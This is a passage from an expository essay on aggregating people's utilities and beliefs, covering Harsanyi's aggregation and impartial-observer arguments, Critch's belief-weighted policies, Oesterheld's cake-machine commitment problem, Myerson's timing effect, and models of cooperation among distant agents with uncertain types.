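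Parties who share the same vague beliefs can even agree for opposite reasons, as Kurata and Nakamura (2025) point out in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*. Two politicians, Ann and Bob, both think the probability of a certain state could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. A reform would give Ann a utility of 30 in that state and −70 otherwise, and Bob −70 in that state and 30 otherwise. The status quo gives both 0. Neither can conclude that the status quo is at least as good, because the reform is better for Ann if the probability is 0.8 and for Bob if it is 0.2. An evaluator who deferred to their shared hesitation would not reject the reform either, even though it produces an average utility of −20 in both states. Kurata and Nakamura therefore think she should defer to shared hesitation only when the parties' tastes about the relevant outcomes don't conflict.

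### Averaging tastes and beliefs separately

Gilboa and colleagues would apply Pareto indifference only to prospects whose outcomes have probabilities everyone agrees on. A bet on a coin that everybody considers fair qualifies, but a bet on rain doesn't if the parties disagree about the weather. They prove that the evaluator's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions, and her probabilities a weighted sum of their probabilities, with a separate set of weights. A good forecaster could therefore have a large influence on the group's beliefs and a small one on its goals. (As with Harsanyi's original condition, making the weights positive requires stronger assumptions.)

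The part about tastes is Harsanyi's theorem applied to the prospects that qualify. More surprisingly, a condition on agreed probabilities also determines what the evaluator believes about rain. Take any event that every party thinks has a probability of 1/2. They are all indifferent between a prize if it happens and the same prize if it doesn't, so the evaluator must be indifferent too, and must also give it 1/2. The proof extends this to show that she gives two events the same probability whenever every party does. Her probability for an event is therefore a function of the parties' probabilities for it, and because this function respects mixtures, it must be linear. The proof requires events that the parties can divide into parts as improbable as they like, which a rich enough set of coin tosses would supply.

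An evaluator who weights both beliefs equally gives rain a probability of 0.5 and each gentleman an even chance of winning, so she sees no merit in the duel. But averaging can produce absurd results when the parties disagree because they know different things. Suppose two detectives think that the butler did it with probability 0.49, the gardener with probability 0.49 and the cook with probability 0.02. One then learns that the gardener is innocent, and the other learns that the butler is. Each now gives the cook a probability of about 0.04, so the average is also about 0.04, although together they have proved that the cook did it.

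The restricted Pareto condition fails here too, as Mongin and Pivato show with an example of the same form. Both detectives would rather bet on the cook's innocence than on the cook's guilt, and they agree on all the probabilities, so the condition requires the evaluator to share their preference. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) replies that an evaluator who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition already knows enough to pool their private information. In this example, she can see that each detective has ruled somebody out.

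Another difficulty is that the group's belief after new evidence depends on whether it averages the parties' probabilities before or after updating. Suppose one party gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.1, and they then see evidence that is nine times as likely if the hypothesis is true. If they average first, the group's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If they update first, their probabilities become about 0.99 and 0.5, which average about 0.74. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that a group that also updates like a rational individual must combine values linearly but beliefs geometrically. In this example, taking the geometric average of the odds gives a probability of 0.9 in either order.

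### Why the parties would rather bet

These proposals are for an evaluator who wants to judge soundly on everyone's behalf. People making a deal for themselves have another option. Suppose the two parties must divide a prize, each party's utility is her share, and they will see tomorrow's weather before dividing it.

| Policy | What party 1 expects | What party 2 expects |
|---|---|---|
| Split the prize evenly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
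| Party 1 gets it if it rains, party 2 if it doesn't | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Both prefer the bet by a wide margin. There is only one prize, so their expectations can't both be accurate, and Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, don't consider the bet an improvement. They accept trade between people who want different things, because "tastes cannot be wrong", but think trade based on incompatible beliefs suggests that somebody is mistaken. They count a change as an improvement only if there is some single belief under which everyone would prefer it. The bet fails this test because party 1 would prefer it only if rain were more likely than not, and party 2 only if rain were less likely than not.

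This is a reasonable standard for a regulator, but it isn't clear why the parties would adopt it. Each must decide whether to join a compromise using her own beliefs, and by those beliefs, a ban on betting lowers her expected utility by 0.4. Each does have reason to ask why the other is so willing to bet. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) assumes that the parties have already done this and still disagree after taking each other's beliefs into account.

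### Weights that follow the evidence

Critch asks what an efficient policy looks like for two parties who share a machine and disagree about what it will observe. Let *P*ᵢ(*o*) be the probability that party *i* gives to observation *o*, and let *E*ᵢ(*a* | *o*) be the utility she would expect from act *a* after seeing *o*. The policy selects an act *a*ₒ for each observation. If it can also randomize at the start, the achievable expected utilities form a convex set, so by the geometric argument an efficient policy maximizes some weighted sum of them. We can then rearrange the sum:

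∑ᵢ *w*ᵢ ∑ₒ *P*ᵢ(*o*)*E*ᵢ(*a*ₒ | *o*) = ∑ₒ [∑ᵢ *w*ᵢ*P*ᵢ(*o*)*E*ᵢ(*a*ₒ | *o*)].

The expression in brackets depends only on what the policy does after *o*, so we can maximize it separately for each observation. Once the machine has observed *o*, party *i*'s weight becomes *w*ᵢ*P*ᵢ(*o*), her original weight multiplied by the probability she gave to *o*. The machine also uses her own beliefs to evaluate how well an act serves her. Critch proves the same result for a series of acts and observations, where the multiplier is the probability party *i* gave to everything observed so far, given the acts taken. If the parties have identical beliefs, their multipliers are equal, so their relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

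With equal starting weights, party 1 counts nine times as much as party 2 after rain, and a ninth as much after a dry day. In the impossibility proof, no single utility function could combine these two sets of weights. Critch's machine can use both because the value it assigns to an outcome can depend on what it has observed. It satisfies ex ante Pareto in full, even when the unanimity is spurious, so an efficient policy would let the gentlemen duel if that were their only way to bet on their disagreement.

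Fixed equal weights allow the bet on the prize, since every division gives the same total, but they rule out a similar bet in Critch's own example. There, half a cake is worth 20 to each of two people and a whole cake is worth 30. One is 90% sure the cake will look red, and the other is 90% sure it will look green. If whoever is right gets the whole cake, each expects 27. Equal weights always split the cake, because 20 + 20 is more than 30, so each gets only 20. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) goes through every pair of fixed weights and shows that each pair leaves at least one person with less than 27. The bet is better than splitting only when the disagreement is large. If each were only 60% sure, betting the whole cake would be worth 18 to each, and the shifting weights would still split it.

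Small disagreements can have a large effect if they persist. Suppose party 1 gives rain a 60% chance every day and party 2 gives it 50%. Each rainy day multiplies party 1's weight relative to party 2's by 1.2, and each dry day multiplies it by 0.8. If the parties start with equal weights, party 1 has about six times the weight of party 2 after ten rainy days in a row.

It seems odd that predicting the weather well should give someone's goals more weight. Critch's proof treats the weights as probabilities in an imaginary world where a coin toss has picked one party, whose beliefs are correct and whose utility function is the right one to maximize. In that world, evidence for a party's beliefs is also evidence for her values. Critch admits that this mixes up facts and values, and suggests that someone acting on such a policy might feel that she was discovering moral truths by observing the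 world. The parties don't have to believe in the coin toss, since they accept the shifts in weight only because each expects them to favor her.

### Parties who see different evidence

Distant parties with different beliefs can't reach an efficient compromise by adopting one fixed weighted sum of their utilities. They could adopt one fixed rule, but it would have to include everyone's initial beliefs as well as everyone's utility function and starting weight. An agent who wanted to help a party devoted to art would have to choose the project that party would expect to produce the most art, even if she thought another project would produce more.

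Critch's machine also makes a single series of observations, whereas each distant party makes her own. If utilities are additively separable, we can group the terms of the sum by location as well as by observation. After seeing *o*, party *j* should multiply party *i*'s weight by the probability that party *i* initially assigned to party *j* seeing *o*. If everyone started with the same probabilities, this multiplier is the same for every *i* and makes no difference, however much the parties' evidence differs, so Treutlein's argument for common weights still holds.

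When the parties start with different beliefs, an efficient compromise gives their values different weights in different places. Suppose party 1 expects 90% of regions to be rainy, party 2 expects 10%, and their starting weights are equal. Agents in rainy regions should then mostly serve party 1's values, and agents in dry regions should mostly serve party 2's, whatever the agents' own values are. Each party therefore expects to benefit from 90% of regions.

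However, the parties must use the probabilities they held before anyone observed the outcome. Suppose I have seen rain in my region, and you, far away, give rain there a probability of one half. If I used my current beliefs, I would give rain a probability of 1 and count my own values double, and I would do the same for a dry day if I had seen one. You would have no reason to accept this, because you would be betting against someone who already knew the answer. If you did the same in your region, we would both be favouring ourselves, which wastes some of the gains from cooperation. To avoid this, we would both have to act on terms we would have accepted before seeing our evidence.

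People on Earth who disagree can compare their evidence, and may find that one of them knew something the other didn't. Distant parties can't find out whether they disagree because they have seen different evidence or because they started with different probabilities. The weights should stay fixed in the first case and shift in the second. Distant parties also have to guess what those starting probabilities were. An agent who sees no connection between what parties value and what they expect would make the same guess about all of them, and her weights would hardly change. But parties who care most about very large universes, for example, might plausibly also think such universes more likely than other parties do. An efficient compromise would then give those parties extra weight wherever the evidence favored a large universe.

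## The impartial observer and commitments made before knowing one's position

People who settle their terms before seeing any evidence don't yet know whom those terms will favour. Harsanyi assumed more extreme ignorance in another argument for utilitarianism, in which people don't even know who they are. He sketched this argument in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953), two years before he published the aggregation theorem. The economist William Vickrey had described a similar idea in a single paragraph in 1945. He thought we should compare two economies by asking which one someone would join if she had an equal chance of "landing in the shoes of each member of it".

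### An equal chance of being anyone

Vickrey's observer knows what incomes people have but not which will be hers, and she judges every income by her own tastes. If everyone has the same attitude to risk, all such observers rank income distributions by average utility. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, objects that people clearly differ in how much risk they will accept, and that someone who judges every life by her own tastes is hardly impartial. In 1955 Harsanyi changed the thought experiment so that the observer takes on each person's tastes as well as their circumstances.

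As Mongin reconstructs it, Harsanyi's argument has four premises:

- Rationality: the observer's preferences among lotteries over who she is and what happens satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- Equal chance: one outcome is morally at least as good as another if and only if she likes it at least as much, given an equal chance of being each person.
- Acceptance: when she imagines being Mei, she ranks the options as Mei does.
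- Uniformity: everyone who takes the observer's role makes the same comparisons between being one person in one outcome and being another person in another.

Suppose Mei's and Ravi's utilities both run from 0 to 1. By acceptance, the observer ranks all lotteries as Mei does when she imagines being Mei, so her utility for being Mei is a positive affine transformation of Mei's own. Say it is 10 + 40*u*ₘ, and her utility for being Ravi is 20 + 20*u*ᵣ. With an equal chance of being either, her expected utility is

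½(10 + 40*u*ₘ) + ½(20 + 20*u*ᵣ) = 15 + 20*u*ₘ + 10*u*ᵣ.

This is a weighted sum plus a constant. The premises imply ex ante Pareto without assuming it. If Mei and Ravi both like *p* at least as much as *q*, so does the observer, whichever of them she turns out to be.

*Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi's claim that the observer would maximize the arithmetical mean of everyone's utilities "without any additional ethical postulates". This is true only after we convert the utilities to the observer's scale. On the original scales, Mei's utility counts twice as much as Ravi's, because the observer thinks the difference between Mei's worst and best outcomes is twice as large as the difference between Ravi's. So an equal chance of being each person gives equal weights only if we already know how their utilities compare.

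### Does ignorance imply equal probabilities?

Harsanyi defends the equal chance in two steps. First, an impartial judge should reason as if she knew nothing about her own position. Second, someone in that state should consider every position equally likely. Mongin finds neither step compelling but considers the second especially weak. It relies on Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, under which we assign equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour any possibility. That principle has well-known problems.

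In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls made a similar thought experiment famous, in which people choose the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance". He rejected the assumption that they have an equal chance of ending up in each position. He held that they should choose the principles that make the worst position as good as possible, without using probabilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add that Rawls's observer might take the place of a representative of any social class, while Harsanyi's might be any individual.

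Suppose one society gives three people utilities of 10, 10 and 1, and another gives each of them 3. Harsanyi's observer picks the first society because its average utility is higher (7 rather than 3), while Rawls's picks the second because its worst-off person has more. An expected utility maximizer would agree with Rawls only if she thought her chance of being the third person was more than 7/9. Someone who knows nothing about her position seems to have no reason to be that confident.

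We can also reject equal probabilities and still use probabilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call Rawls's reason for excluding probabilities spurious, because an observer can have them without accepting Laplace's principle. Mongin develops a version of the argument in which each observer uses her own probabilities. If the observer above thinks she has a 60% chance of being Mei, her utility for the two of them becomes 24*u*ₘ + 8*u*ᵣ plus a constant, so Mei has three times Ravi's weight. The result is still a weighted sum, but different observers can arrive at different sums.

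A defender could instead say that the equal chance of being each person is a way of treating people equally. It is natural to want equal treatment from a moral judge, but assuming it at the start weakens the argument because it leaves less to derive. As Mongin points out, Harsanyi's interesting claim was that we could begin with ignorance and end with utilitarianism.

### Comparing one life with another

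Acceptance determines how the observer should rank two outcomes for Mei, but not whether it is better to be Mei in one outcome or Ravi in another. In Amartya Sen's example, the observer has to decide whether it is worse to eat pork as a devout Muslim or to eat beef as a devout Hindu.

Some critics object that if the observer really took on another person's feelings and beliefs, she would no longer be the one making the comparison. Harsanyi avoided this problem by asking her to compare causes. She considers what it would be like to live in a certain situation under the influence of whatever gave Mei her preferences, and then does the same for Ravi. She can work this out from psychology without feeling what they feel. Harsanyi admitted that nobody knew enough psychology to do it well, but he thought observers who did know enough would all agree.

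Mongin disagrees. He adapts a fable by La Fontaine in which a banker would rather be poor and light-hearted like the shoemaker, while the shoemaker would rather be rich and worried like the banker. Each might know exactly what the other's life is like and what made the other that way. Their disagreement isn't about psychology, so learning more psychology need not end it. Acceptance doesn't settle it either, because it covers only comparisons between two situations of the same person.

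This objection seems right, and it means that each observer may have her own weighted sum. An art-lover and someone who wants to reduce suffering could both imagine an equal chance of being either person, and still disagree about how much a painting matters to one compared with how much a prevented illness matters to the other. That is disappointing for a moral theory. Distant parties would also lose some of the gains from cooperation, since they need to use the same weights.

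### Accidents of birth and life chances

Harsanyi's rationality premise also includes the assumption that two kinds of chance are equally good. The observer faces a lottery over who she will be, and the people she might become face lotteries over what happens to them. This assumption is why Harsanyi could reply to Diamond that natural chance had already provided a fair lottery before anyone needed a kidney.

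Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, separate "accidents of birth" from "life chances". They keep acceptance and assume that each person satisfies independence for the lotteries she faces. The observer need only satisfy it for lotteries over who she is. If no lottery is better than another for everybody, the observer then maximizes

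∑ᵢ *z*ᵢφᵢ(*U*ᵢ),

where *z*ᵢ is her probability of being person *i*, *U*ᵢ is that person's expected utility, and φᵢ is an increasing function that may bend. Harsanyi's weighted sum is the special case in which every φᵢ is a straight line.

The table shows the difference this makes when Mei and Ravi both need the same kidney, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it. In every row, the observer has a one-half chance of receiving it.

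| What the observer faces | Both φs straight | Both φs square roots | Square root for Mei, straight for Ravi |
|---|---|---|---|
| She may be either, and Mei gets the kidney | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| She may be either, and a coin decides | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| She is Mei, and a coin decides | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| She is Ravi, and a coin decides | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

If the φs are straight lines, the observer doesn't care whether the chance comes from a real coin toss or an accident of birth. If they are square roots, she prefers the coin toss, as Diamond did. Grant and colleagues prove that an observer of their kind always likes the coin toss at least as much exactly when no φ curves upwards. The last column represents another concern. Mei may be more comfortable with risk than Ravi, in which case the observer would rather face the coin toss as Mei. The φs are the same for everyone, up to a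 choice of scale, only if she doesn't care who faces comparable risks.

Respecting people's attitudes to risk doesn't always favour fair lotteries. If everyone hated uncertainty and the observer hardly minded it, she might prefer a society that settled people's fates before they were born. All the uncertainty would then be part of her imaginary lottery, and no actual person would have to face it.

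Harsanyi could reply that a fully rational observer would treat a chance in the birth lottery like any other chance. But no lottery ever decided who would be Mei and who would be Ravi, so it is odd to tell Ravi that he has already had his chance at the kidney.

### The cake machine

People can also have a selfish reason to set terms before they know their positions. In Oesterheld's example, agent 1 likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 has the opposite tastes. Tomorrow each will get two buttons that control a distant cake machine, but can press only one. The first button sends a unit of cake to the agent who presses it, and the second sends 1.2 units to the other agent. The machine makes a single flavour, and today neither agent knows which.

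Suppose the two flavours are equally likely and the favourite flavour is worth 2 per unit. Because the agents' positions are symmetric today, equal weights seem reasonable. If the machine then turns out to make vanilla, agent 1 can produce 1 unit of utility for herself or 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 for agent 2, so under equal weights she sends her cake to agent 2. Agent 2 can produce 2 for herself or 1.2 for agent 1, so she keeps hers and ends up with everything.

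At this point agent 1 would like to change the weights. Variance normalization would now give her twice the weight of agent 2, and each would send their cake to the other. If they reset the weights this way whichever flavour comes up, they do better than by acting selfishly, but worse than they could have done.

| Policy | If vanilla: agent 1, agent 2 | If strawberry: agent 1, agent 2 | What each expects today |
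|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 1.5 |
| Weights reset once the flavour is known | 1.2, 2.4 | 2.4, 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Equal weights fixed today | 0, 4.4 | 4.4, 0 | 2.2 |

Fixed weights are best today because each flavour goes to the agent who likes it more. Tomorrow, however, neither of the last two policies is wasteful. If the cake is vanilla, utilities of 1.2 and 2.4 are as efficient as 0 and 4.4. Resetting the weights is wasteful only when we consider both flavours together, because agent 1 gets vanilla cake she doesn't much like in return for giving up strawberry cake she would have loved.

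Oesterheld concludes that both agents should commit to equal weights today, even though one of them will then end up with nothing instead of the 1 it would have had without a compromise. This is like buying insurance, except that the agents can't sign a contract and nobody can force the loser to keep the commitment.

Whether an agent favors the commitment depends on the probability *p* of vanilla. Agent 1 expects 4.4(1 − *p*) from fixed equal weights and 2.4 − 1.2*p* from resetting them, so she prefers the fixed weights only if *p* is below 0.625. By the same reasoning, agent 2 prefers them only if *p* is above 0.375. At *p* = 0.7, agent 1 expects 1.32 from the fixed weights and 1.56 from resetting, so she would rather wait.

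Another arrangement made today would still be better for both agents than resetting the weights. With weights of 5 to 3 in agent 1's favour, agent 2 is indifferent between her buttons if the machine makes vanilla. If she then tosses a coin to choose, agent 1 expects 1.74 and agent 2 expects 2.38. But they would have to agree on the probability, the weights and the coin toss.

### Myerson's timing effect

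The cake machine illustrates a general problem with rules for choosing among combinations of utilities. A rule may recommend one plan if we apply it before the uncertainty resolves and another if we apply it afterward. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, asked which rules avoid this.

Myerson's first theorem concerns *linearity*. Suppose two sets of options are equally likely to become available. A linear rule gives each person the same expected utility whether we apply it to plans made in advance or wait to see which set we have. Myerson proved that a linear rule that always picks a Pareto-optimal result must be utilitarian, that is, it must maximize a weighted sum of utilities with fixed weights. In the cake problem, equal weights give each agent 2.2 whether they apply the rule today or tomorrow. Variance normalization gives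 each agent 2.2 if they apply it today and 1.8 if they wait.

The second theorem uses the weaker condition of *concavity*, which allows timing to matter as long as nobody does worse in expectation by planning early. If a rule also picks Pareto-optimal results and never changes its choice when an unchosen option is removed, it must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. An egalitarian rule gives everyone equal utility on some scale where possible. Such a rule gives the two agents about 1.55 each if they wait, whichever flavour comes up, and 2.2 each if they plan today.

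The Nash bargaining solution isn't on this list, and under it, planning early can leave someone worse off than waiting. Suppose two people get nothing unless they agree, and two cases are equally likely. In the first they can have 1 each, and in the second they can have any combination on the straight line from (2, 0) to (0, 1). If they wait to learn which case they are in, the Nash solution gives them (1, 1) in the first and (1, 0.5) in the second, so they expect 1 and 0.75. If they instead apply it in advance to plans covering both cases, they expect 1.25 and 0.625. The second person would rather wait, even though the early plan is efficient.

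Myerson's theorems give parties who want a consistent rule a reason to use fixed weights, but they don't determine what the weights should be. They also don't give the losing agent a reason to stick to those weights once she knows the flavour.

### Keeping a commitment nobody made

If the agents in the cake problem can bind themselves today, they should. Even a causal decision theorist could agree, as long as enough other people were also binding themselves. The case is harder for an agent who first thinks about the problem tomorrow, when she already knows that the machine makes vanilla. If agent 1 is updateless, she still sends her cake away, because that was part of the best policy from today's standpoint.

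In a large universe, she may not need to be updateless to send the cake. If strawberry machines are as common as vanilla ones, and she cares about other strawberry-lovers' cake as much as her own, gains elsewhere make up for her loss. But if she has just learned that the laws of physics allow only vanilla machines, then nobody with her tastes gains anywhere, and her only reason to send the cake is that things could have turned out differently.

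So updatelessness matters mostly for facts that hold everywhere. Oesterheld lists open questions that might affect what cooperators can do, including whether there is suffering in fundamental physics and whether civilizations can create new universes in laboratories. An answer could make one value system much easier to help than the others throughout the multiverse. He doubts that the weights would change much in practice. But he considers any information that would change them a lot potentially harmful, and thinks it would be important to persuade cooperators to become updateless before they learn it.

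He also imagines a hard-to-find way to reprogram parts of the multiverse. Using it draws on a supply that all civilizations share. A civilization that discovers this method may be tempted to stop compromising and use the whole supply for its own values. If cooperators keep the weights they would have chosen before anyone knew who would make the discovery, that civilization uses the supply for everybody.

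### Is there an original position?

The Center on Long-Term Risk post on cooperation heuristics illustrates this idea with two brothers who share a pizza. One likes pizza more and is hungrier. Equal halves seem fair, but if the brothers had made a rule before either knew who would be hungrier, both could have gained by giving the hungrier one more. Perhaps the less hungry brother should therefore accept a smaller piece, even though they never made that rule.

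The post is tentative about updatelessness and sceptical about using it in a multiverse-wide compromise. One worry is that people may be psychologically unable to follow through once they learn they are on the losing side. Another is that there seems to be no true original position. The brothers can think back to a time before either knew who would be hungrier, but people considering a compromise with distant agents already know what they value and usually have some idea of how popular or easy to satisfy those values are. They could reason from what they knew when they first understood the argument for updatelessness, but by then they already knew a good deal about their prospects. The extreme option is a "logical prior", which would give probabilities even to facts one could in principle work out by reasoning alone. The author admits to not knowing what that means.

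A third worry is that people may commit to fixed weights only because they expect to win, in which case their commitment is no evidence that others will commit too. In the cake problem with a 70% chance of vanilla, agent 2 would happily commit to equal weights, but if she does so because she expects to win, she shouldn't infer that agent 1 will do the same.

This objection is strongest against agents who choose to be updateless case by case. Someone who adopts updatelessness as a general policy, before checking whether it favours her, has a reason that others could share. The post similarly concedes that it may be reasonable to commit now to acting as though one had committed earlier, if further thought shows that the earlier commitment would have been rational. But few people will think about that question with no idea of which answer suits them.

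### A real lottery or an imaginary one

Harsanyi's observer and Oesterheld's agents both choose before they know their positions, but for different reasons. In the moral argument, the lottery over identities is only a way of describing impartiality, so nobody has to show that Mei really had a one-half chance of being Ravi. A trader who wants more art has no prior commitment to impartiality, so the probabilities have to be ones she held, or at least should have held, before she learned her position. If strawberry machines were always very unlikely, a strawberry-lover can't ask for equal weights by arguing that ignorance makes everything equally probable.

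In other respects the trader has an easier task. Each agent in the cake problem knows her own tastes and is uncertain only about the flavour, so she resembles Vickrey's observer more than Harsanyi's. Mongin's complaint that Vickrey's observer isn't impartial enough doesn't apply to her, because she isn't trying to be impartial. She also doesn't have to compare being herself with being somebody else, and the dispute over accidents of birth doesn't arise because all her uncertainty is about outcomes.

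An art-lover whose prior covers only her circumstances can ask which policy would produce the most art, given how likely art-lovers were to be rich or poor, or well or badly placed to help others. The answer may still favour some parties. For example, if art-lovers could always expect to control most of the resources, they could demand generous terms even before any of them knew her own share. It is less clear what happens if her prior also covers her own values.

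If her prior also includes a chance that she would have wanted to reduce suffering instead, she is in the position of Harsanyi's observer and faces the same difficulties. She has to decide how much art is worth as much as a given reduction in suffering, and the example of the banker and the shoemaker shows that knowing all the facts may not settle this. She also needs a reason to care about what she would have wanted. Agent 1 already liked strawberry before the flavour was known, and judged by that preference, the commitment raised her expected utility from 1.8 to 2.2. The art-lover can't do the same calculation for a time before she had any values, because she didn't yet want anything that a policy could give her more of.

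## Arriving at the same objective without communication

Even an agent who has decided how impartial to be and from what standpoint to choose may not know which function to maximize. Harsanyi's evaluator knows the parties' utility functions, but a distant party has to guess them, and she gains most if the others independently arrive at nearly the same function to maximize as she does.

### What a party has to estimate

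To calculate the shared function, Alice would have to estimate which value systems exist among agents whose decisions correlate with hers, how common and powerful each one is, what its adherents want her to do in her part of the universe, and what weights everyone else will choose.

Oesterheld leaves out agents who couldn't take part. Cooperators must care about distant places, be able to help others, and have values that others can discover. He thinks biological and cultural evolution give us at least weak evidence about those values. In *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred consider it nearly impossible for humans today to work out an alien civilization's exact values, but they are fairly confident about some broad guesses. For example, agents who think about this kind of cooperation probably prefer more resources to fewer, so they would welcome chances to trade.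 We can use such a guess to identify what might help these agents, but not to decide how much weight to give them.

Ignorance also benefits some values more than others. In his Center on Long-Term Risk post on cooperation heuristics, Lukas Gloor points out that many agents presumably know of simple views such as utilitarianism, while few know of parochial ones. So even if everyone agreed on the ideal weights, parochial values would probably get less help than those weights imply.

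Learning some facts can harm the parties. In a game of Oesterheld's, similar players stand in a long line, and each can either keep $2 or send $5 to the next player. If nobody knows her place in the line, each has reason to send the $5, since the player before her will probably do the same. If they know their places, the first player has no predecessor and keeps her $2. The second can foresee this, so she keeps hers too, and the same reasoning can apply to every player after her. A civilization that learned it was the most powerful would be in the first player's position.

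### A model with uncertain partners

In the model with Alice and Bob, everybody knows who the parties are. Treutlein extends it to parties who don't. Each of *n* agents has a *type*, a combination of values and circumstances. An agent of type *t* knows her own type and assigns probability *p*(*t*′ | *t*) to any given other agent having type *t*′. This belief can depend on her own type. For example, an art-lover may think that art-lovers are common because she is one.

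Suppose utilities are additively separable and agents of the same type act alike. Let *u*(*t*′, *t*) be the utility that an agent of type *t* gets from what one agent of type *t*′ does. Her expected utility is then

*u*(*t*, *t*) + (*n* − 1) ∑ *p*(*t*′ | *t*) *u*(*t*′, *t*),

where the sum covers all types *t*′, including her own. The first term is what she produces for herself, and the second is what the other *n* − 1 agents produce for her. If *n* is large, the first term hardly matters.

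For example, suppose there are two equally likely types, and each agent can produce either 3 units for her own type or 2 units for both types. With one other agent, she expects 2 + 2 = 4 units for her type if everyone helps both types and 3 + ½ × 3 = 4.5 if everyone is selfish. With ten others, she expects 2 + 20 = 22 if everyone helps and 3 + 15 = 18 if everyone is selfish. The 1 unit she gives up by helping is more than the 0.5 units she expects to gain from one other agent's help, but much less than the 5 units she expects to gain from ten.

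When *n* is large, a compromise benefits type *t* if

∑ *p*(*t*′ | *t*) × (what an agent of type *t*′ adds for type *t*) > *p*(*t* | *t*) × (what an agent of type *t* gives up),

where the sum now covers only the other types. If she is certain that everyone shares her type, she can't gain from trade. If she is certain that some type doesn't exist, she expects nothing from it, however generous its members would be.

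Treutlein shows that the same formula can account for agents who don't reason as cooperators do. A cooperating agent reduces the probability of each type according to how unlikely its members are to cooperate. With many agents, reducing all the probabilities by the same factor makes no difference. But if agents of her own type are more likely than others to share her way of deciding, she should reduce the other types' probabilities more than her own type's, which leaves her less to gain from cooperating.

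How quickly the gains shrink depends on the parties' utilities. Suppose there are two types, and each agent thinks any other agent has a chance *q* of belonging to the other type. If utility is the square root of the resources spent on a type's values, each agent can provide *x* units of utility for her own type and *y* for the other, where (*x*, *y*) lies on the quarter circle *x*² + *y*² = 1. When everybody follows the same plan, she expects (1 − *q*)*x* + *qy* from each other agent. As *q* falls, the best plan provides a smaller *y*, and she is also less likely to meet an agent of the other type who provides it. Her gain therefore falls roughly with the square of *q*, which Stuart Armstrong called a "double decrease".

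With logarithmic utilities, gains shrink less as *q* falls. The best plan gives the other type a share *q* of each agent's resources. If each agent has a billion units and *q* falls from 0.5 to 0.1, that share falls from 500 million units to 100 million, but its logarithm only falls from 20.0 to 18.4. Most of the decrease in gains comes from the lower chance of receiving help, so gains fall roughly in proportion to *q*. The table applies Treutlein's formulas to three values of *q*.

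| Chance that another agent has the other type | Gain with square-root utilities | Gain with logarithmic utilities, 100 units each | Gain with logarithmic utilities, a billion units each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 17% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |

The logarithmic percentages are based on one unit of resources having zero utility, and a different zero point would change them. The slower decline doesn't depend on that choice.

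In these examples the agents disagree about which type is more common. If everyone agrees that one type makes up three quarters of the population, both types can still gain a good deal. On the quarter circle, selfish play gives them expected utilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and the Nash solution increases these to 0.92 and 0.39. Treutlein uses Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's version of the solution, which raises each type's gain to the power of its probability before multiplying. Splitting one type into two identical types doesn't change the result, so the parties have to know the probabilities but no longer have to decide how many adherents count as one party.

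### When two groups can make a deal

In Treutlein's model, all agents start with the same probabilities and differ only because each has learned her own type. Finnveden instead considers how much evidence an agent's choice provides about each group, and derives a condition for groups in very different situations.

In one example, agents who want paperclips can each give up 1 paperclip to make 6 staples, and agents who want staples can each give up 1 staple to make 1 paperclip. If an agent joins a deal, others in her group are 20 percentage points more likely to join, and those in the other group are 10 points more likely. Suppose the deal is that each agent who wants paperclips makes 6 staples and each agent who wants staples makes *k* paperclips.

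With one agent on each side, no value of *k* works. The paperclip-lover gives up 1 paperclip for a tenth of *k*, so she gains only if *k* is above 10. The staple-lover gives up *k* staples for a tenth of 6, so she gains only if *k* is below 0.6. With two large groups of equal size, the paperclip-lovers gain if 0.1*k* is greater than 0.2 × 1, and the staple-lovers gain if 0.1 × 6 is greater than 0.2*k*. Any *k* between 2 and 3 satisfies both conditions.

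More generally, let *g* be what one agent's help adds for the other group and *l* what it costs her own. If one side can adjust how much it gives, a deal is possible when

(*c*₁₂*c*₂₁ / *c*₁₁*c*₂₂) × (*g*₁*g*₂ / *l*₁*l*₂) > 1,

where *c*₁₂ is the influence that an agent in group 1 thinks she has on each agent in group 2, and so on. In the example, this is (0.01/0.04) × 6 = 1.5. Group sizes drop out because *k* can make up for a difference in numbers.

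However, they drop out only if both groups agree on the numbers. Finnveden notes that agents may take their own existence as evidence that their kind is common. If each group overestimates its relative size by a quarter, the paperclip-lovers want *k* above 2.5 and the staple-lovers want it below 2.4, so they miss a deal that would have benefited both. He is optimistic that cooperation can survive a lot of variation and uncertainty, but this deal can tolerate little of either.

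### Why equilibrium doesn't select the weights

Game theorists often narrow down what players might do by looking for an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's act is best for her given what the others do. If utilities are separable, players act selfishly in every Nash equilibrium.

Treutlein therefore turns to *dependency equilibria*, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over everyone's acts, which implies how likely the others' acts are given each act an agent might choose. Under these conditional probabilities, every act with positive probability must give her at least as much expected utility as any alternative. To cover acts with probability zero, the definition assigns them small probabilities and lets these shrink towards zero. In the donation game, universal cooperation is a dependency equilibrium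 if each player believes that the others would almost certainly match her choice. Universal defection is also a dependency equilibrium.

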